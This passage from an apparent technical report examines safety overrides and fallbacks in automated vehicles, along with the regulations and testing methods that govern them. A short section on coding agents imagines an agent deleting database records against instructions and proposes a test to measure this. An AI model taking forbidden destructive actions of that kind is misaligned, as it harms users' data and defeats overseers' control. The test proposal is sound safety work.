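Correction did worse partly because the nearest safe action lies at the edge of what is safe. After a few such corrections, the policy has little margin for error, and a small rounding error can make the action unsafe. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that a sudden switch to a backup controller was better for training than small continuous corrections, because it let the policy explore freely until the last moment.

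Both benchmark tasks were simple, and the blocking method for continuous controls was the researchers' own first attempt, so the ranking may not hold for cars. Krasowski and colleagues also stress that the guarantee requires a correct model of the system and accurate observations.

### Four industrial designs

Waymo's checking layer does the same job as SafetyNet's, but it is partly trained, so an engineer may not be able to read all of its limits as a list of rules.

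NVIDIA's pairing of an end-to-end model with a conventional stack is closer to Mosaic. A second planner can often supply a path when the first fails, but Mosaic's 197 joint failures suggest that two different kinds of planner may not fail independently.

Mobileye's scheme avoids a problem with simple voting. Three systems can propose three different paths, and then there is no majority. Mobileye therefore has its "Guardian" answer only whether the "Primary" path is valid:

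- If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback drives.
- If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the Fallback still has a good one.
- If the Fallback is faulty, the car does not use it, because the Guardian has accepted the Primary's path.

No single failure causes harm, and a false alarm from the Guardian does not even cause a needless stop.

Tesla has gone furthest towards learning. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in 2024, described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The change applied to how the car plans its route through traffic, so some fixed limits may remain. Tesla's cars also have a separate automatic emergency braking system.

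### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Critics of hand-written driving code argue that it cannot keep up with real traffic. Vitelli and colleagues explain that engineers must add a term or adjust the weights for each new situation, and often again for each new city. Each addition can also conflict with existing code. Waymo found this when a new prediction method triggered an old rule for clearing the way, and its cars drove on past school buses. A rule can also reject a good plan, which is one reason SafetyNet's car became more passive.

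But most of these objections concern rules for how to drive, which are much harder to write than rules for what a car must never do. Vitelli and colleagues also make this distinction, saying that balancing comfort against progress takes endless adjustment, while banning paths through obstacles takes little. An engineer can test such a ban separately and keep it when the company retrains the network. Mosaic can also record which planner's path the verifier rejected and why. With an end-to-end network alone, engineers have to infer from tests whether the car will stop at every red light.

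Mosaic's verifier guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision within two seconds, provided that the car has detected everyone nearby and that they keep their speed and direction. This limited guarantee was still enough to prevent most of the avoidable collisions in the test.

GIGAFLOW's score is the best evidence here for the end-to-end side, and it suggests that a strong learned planner needs few hand-written driving rules. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a planner can do without fixed limits, because those limits matter most in rare events. Even a planner with no collisions in 1,118 scenes could have a true collision rate of one in 370. A more direct test would be to run GIGAFLOW's plans through Mosaic's verifier and count the collisions it prevents and the good plans it rejects.

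## Standards and tests for the switch between rules and learned control

Vehicle safety laws mostly regulate what a car does and leave its internal design to the manufacturer. They rarely mention learned policies, but several set requirements for overrides and fallbacks. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), is the most precise.

### Emergency braking in the United States

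eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* tests for both false activation and failure to avoid a collision, because a system could pass either test alone by never braking or by braking for everything. The car must avoid a stationary vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h (50 mph) without help from the driver. It must also avoid adult and child dummies, in some tests after dark.

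The false-activation tests use two scenes, both in daylight at 80 km/h:

- The car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 mm thick, of the kind that road crews lay over trenches.
- The car drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two parked vehicles.

The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 5.5 mph each second. The gentlest slowdowns in NHTSA's Tesla investigation (about 0.15 g) would be within the limit, and the sharpest (about 0.9 g) would far exceed it. The wording covers any automatic braking, and testers may have cruise control on, so a car whose cruise control braked hard for the plate would also fail.

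The test conditions exclude several likely causes of phantom braking. The car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign, and testers avoid rain, fog and low sun. A pass therefore shows that the AEB responds correctly to two known triggers, but gives little indication of how often it brakes needlessly on ordinary roads. NHTSA also considered accepting documents about the manufacturer's development process in place of these tests.

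The AEB must continuously check itself for faults, including blocked sensors, and warn the driver when it finds one. Manufacturers generally may not give drivers a way to turn the AEB off, but they may let it switch off while the car is using another system that "will have a negative ancillary impact on AEB operation". Uber disabled Volvo's AEB in the Tempe car for a similar reason. The exception does not require the other system to brake at least as well as the AEB. Such a requirement would have exposed the weakness in Uber's design.

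The automatic emergency braking standard is binding only for vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

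Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the delay would postpone only the improvement over today's systems. Manufacturers who rushed to meet the collision tests might also make their systems trigger too readily. NHTSA has asked for data on false activations, which would show how serious that risk is.

### What European law requires after a crash

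*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in defined areas, on fixed routes or in car parks. The original rules let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov. The EU lifted this limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

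After a crash, the automated driving system (ADS) must aim to stop the vehicle and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the minimal risk condition. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state. Cruise's robotaxi followed roughly this sequence in San Francisco when it stopped and then began to pull over with a woman underneath, so this clause might not have prevented the car from dragging her.

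A separate clause forbids a vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition until the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. This might have kept the robotaxi still, if its first stop counted as reaching that condition. But the ADS may confirm through its own checks that the cause is gone, and Cruise's software had already got the woman's position wrong. The regulation also gives the highest priority to protecting human life, so clearing a lane cannot justify endangering someone. That priority does not help if the ADS has not detected that anyone is in danger. Koopman's proposal addresses this gap by requiring the car to stay put until it has located everyone nearby.

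Other clauses bear on earlier cases, although none of those vehicles was subject to EU law:

| Earlier failure | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| TuSimple's truck swerved when its crew engaged the ADS at 65 mph | A vehicle with manual and automated modes may switch between them only when stationary |
| Pony.ai's car had no ADS in control after a shutdown | If a failure prevents normal driving, the ADS must still bring the vehicle to a safe stop, allowing for any loss of braking or steering |
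| Uber kept a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ in emergencies | Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have the same limit, but may exceed it in an emergency |
| Companies and investigators disagreed over whether an ADS was driving | The vehicle must record when the ADS switches on or off and when an emergency manoeuvre begins, with the software version |

Under the regulation, the vehicle should also aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure. This limit is meant to reduce the risk of a rear-end collision.

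### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the jurisdictions that apply them, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, while Global Technical Regulations are templates that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

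A country that decides it cannot adopt the template has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving systems (ADS).

Manufacturers must show that their automated driving system (ADS) drives no less safely than a careful, competent person would. They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. According to a UN meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

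A safety case is almost the reverse of the pass/fail tests in FMVSS 127. It can cover situations that no standard test includes, such as the closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered. But its value depends on the reviewer noticing what is missing, which is difficult when the manufacturer drew up the list of hazards. Outsiders can repeat a pass/fail test and compare cars, but a manufacturer can tune its software to pass. For the switch between a rule and a learned policy, regulators need a safety case that justifies the priorities, and fixed tests that check whether the car follows them.

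The UN rules also cover handovers to people. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, a system that relies on a human to take over on request must first verify that the person is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle enters a "mitigated risk condition", a less misleading term than "minimal risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment that paired this fallback with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the figure in the EU regulation.

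An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). A 2022 amendment raised its maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). According to WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, the regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², and it requires an emergency manoeuvre to aim to avoid or mitigate the collision. Uber had set its emergency threshold at 7 m/s² and ruled out hard braking that would make a crash less severe without preventing it.

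### Voluntary standards

Five documents deal more directly with the design of monitors and fallbacks. They come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and two US-based organisations, UL and ASTM. None is law in itself, but regulators can accept them as evidence of compliance and customers can require them by contract.

| Document | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough. Developers look for the conditions that trigger them, in known and unknown scenarios | Voluntary international standard |
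| UL 4600 (2020, since revised) | Asks for a safety case covering the whole autonomous product, including faults and degraded operation, without prescribing a design or pass marks | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Addresses errors in the output of AI components in road vehicles, and ways for the rest of the vehicle to limit their effects | Voluntary specification, a step below a full standard |
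| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment | Technical report with no requirements |
| ASTM F3269 (2017, revised 2021) | Sets out run-time assurance for complex aircraft functions, with a recovery function as the fallback | Voluntary standard practice |

ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to the accidents described here because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and many of the components involved worked as designed. The EU regulation, which is binding, already requires manufacturers to control risks from "functional insufficiencies", and gives false and missed detections as examples.

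The distinction in ISO/IEC TR 5469 matters when a company describes its override as a fixed safety layer. If the monitor depends on a trained perception network, the safety function also contains AI, and the company needs evidence about both the network and the rule. ASTM F3269 comes closest to specifying the switch, but engineers still have to choose the limits and the recovery manoeuvre.

Popov and colleagues call vehicle standards of this kind "guardrails" that leave open how a developer can prove a vehicle is safe enough.

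### What binds chatbots and agents

Legal requirements for language models are much looser. The EU's AI Act (2024) lists certain uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Providers must design systems for these uses so that a human can interrupt them and bring them to a safe halt. General chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside that list. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

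California's SB 243 (2025) comes closer to requiring a particular fallback, because operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. Neither law sets a maximum rate of missed or false activations, so neither has an equivalent of the 0.25 g limit.

A comparable test for coding agents would be fairly easy to write. A tester could give an agent a working password for a dummy database, tell it not to delete anything, and set tasks in which deletion looks like a convenient solution. The tester would then count the deletion commands that the database carried out. A second set of tasks would require harmless changes, to measure how many the safeguards blocked. An agent limited only by instructions would sometimes fail, while one whose password did not permit deletion would pass whatever the model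 did.

### Testing the switch

Replaying a recorded incident is often the cheapest test. Engineers feed the original sensor data into the new software and note when the monitor triggers and which fallback it selects. Uber did this with its recording of the Tempe crash. Engineers also need to replay uneventful recordings to count false activations. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on both kinds of recording.

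In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt the data a monitor receives. They choose a signal, such as an object's speed, a type of error, such as a delay or a frozen value, and how long the error lasts. They then record whether the monitor detects the error, what it does and where the vehicle ends up. In a test based on Tesla's 2021 recall, they would make the data show the car in front moving backwards for a few tenths of a second. To test Cruise's software, they would report a frontal impact as a side impact.

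Measurements of real perception errors can guide how long an injected fault should last. In one part of Popov and colleagues' model, which covers fast driving between intersections, a hazard that the car overlooks stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average before it causes an accident or the car detects it late. At 15 m/s, the lowest speed they count as fast, a car covers 12 metres in that time.

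TuSimple said it tested its trucks' switch to backup components this way. A simple form of the method may also enter US law, since NHTSA has proposed a procedure to verify that an AEB system detects its own malfunctions.

FMVSS 127 already includes tests of simultaneous commands from the driver and automatic emergency braking (AEB). In some collision tests, a device presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. The car may be approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 100 km/h, and the AEB has to add whatever braking is needed to avoid it. In the steel-plate test, the device brakes equally hard, starting 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate, but the AEB must add almost nothing. An arbiter would tend to fail the collision tests if it always deferred to the driver, and would fail the steel-plate test if it always strengthened the driver's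 braking.

The same method can expose conflicts between rules inside an ADS, such as the two that Waymo's cars applied to school buses. Engineers can simulate scenes that trigger two rules at once and check which one the car follows. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, few enough to test each in many variations. Engineers need to write down beforehand which rule in each pair should take priority, or they will have nothing to compare the result with.

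Tests usually begin with a vehicle driving normally, so they can miss dangers that arise after an override has acted. Engineers can start a simulation with the car stopped across an intersection, halfway through a lane change after a shutdown, or stationary with a person beside a wheel, and check what it does over the next minute. A test of the X-62A's guardrails that ended at the first correction would have missed the aircraft bobbing against its altitude limit. Engineers can collect starting points automatically by saving the simulation's state each time an override finishes.

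Silent trial running, often called shadow mode, measures false activations before they can hurt anyone. The override runs in real traffic and records when it would have acted, but does not control the vehicle. Tesla described this approach for radar-based braking in September 2016. Its cars would record where they would have braked, for example at a bridge or road sign, and compare this with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of objects to ignore.

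A thousand cars driving 30 miles a day would cover 900,000 miles in a month. At the earlier example's rate of 12 false alarms per 10,000 miles, they would record about 1,080. Silent running cannot show what happens after an override acts, such as whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. A list of harmless objects can also keep the override from activating if a real obstacle later appears in the same place.

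When either layer changes, engineers should test both together again. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when a new prediction method was combined with an old rule. Engineers can catch such problems by running the old and new policies on the same scenes, each with the old rules and then the new ones. Le Large and colleagues similarly repeated the benchmark after removing Mosaic's verifier or one of its planners. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to follow a separate UN rule on software updates and to give approved software an identification number, which lets an authority match test results to the version in a car.

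### How many miles would be enough

Test driving alone is a very slow way to rule out a rare fault. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average r times per mile. The chance of driving M miles without encountering it is e^(−r × M). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

> e^(−r × M) = 0.05, so M ≈ 3 ÷ r

| Rate to rule out | Miles needed with no event | Time for 950 cars driving 100 miles a day each |
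|---|---|---|
| Once per 10 million miles | 30 million | About 10 months |
| Once per 100 million miles | 300 million | Nearly 9 years |

These two rates are the ends of Cruise's estimate of how often its pull-over fault could cause serious harm. The company had driven a little over five million miles when the fault appeared. Even without an event, those miles would have ruled out only rates above about one per 1.7 million miles. Because one event raises the mileage required, Cruise would have needed about 47 million miles with no second event to show a rate below one per 10 million.

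Even Waymo has so far driven fewer than 300 million driverless miles. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. Counting miles from before an update assumes that the update introduced no fault, but a developer that restarted the count after every update would never finish.

Popov and colleagues put the overall accident rate for an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing that an automated car does better would take about 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one car. A fleet could accumulate those hours much faster, but the researchers consider proof by driving alone impractical before mass deployment because of its cost and the possible risk to the public.

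Targeted tests avoid most of the waiting by creating the rare situation on purpose. The rate of harm is the product of two quantities:

> rate of harm = rate of the dangerous situation × chance that the system fails in it

Suppose a situation occurs once per 10 million miles, and a system passes 300 tests of it without a failure. The chance of failure in that situation is then below 1% at 95% confidence, so the rate of harm is below one per billion miles. A test track or simulator could provide those 300 tests in days. This holds only if the frequency estimate is right and the tests represent how the situation occurs on the road. Running an identical simulation 300 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

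### Situations nobody imagined

Targeted tests can only include situations that someone has thought of or a program has generated. This limitation is serious because several of the accidents involved unusual combinations of events. Cruise's engineers had prepared for a collision with an unidentified object, but their software still failed when another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path and the sensors lost track of her.

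Fault injection partly answers the objection, because a tester can introduce an error without imagining how it would arise. An engineer reviewing the inputs to Cruise's collision software could have asked what would happen if the impact location were wrong. In San Francisco, the pull-over also required a map error, because the car was already in the outermost lane. In any other lane, a wrong impact location alone could have made the car move, so a fairly simple test could have revealed the danger.

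Combinations of errors are harder to cover. If a monitor has 30 inputs and each can fail in five ways, there are 150 single faults, 10,875 pairs involving two inputs and more than 500,000 triples. A simulator can run all the pairs in a range of traffic scenes, but triples soon take a lot of computing time. The simulator also has to model the relevant physics. A simplified lidar model might keep detecting a person pressed against the bumper whom the real sensor would barely register.

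Driving on real roads remains the best way to find situations missing from the engineers' list. It works better when the company also examines near misses and silent activations, which are far more common than crashes. Engineers can then turn each discovery into a set of tests with different speeds, positions and sensor errors. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after three corrections, so a test set that only reproduced the original closures would have been too narrow.
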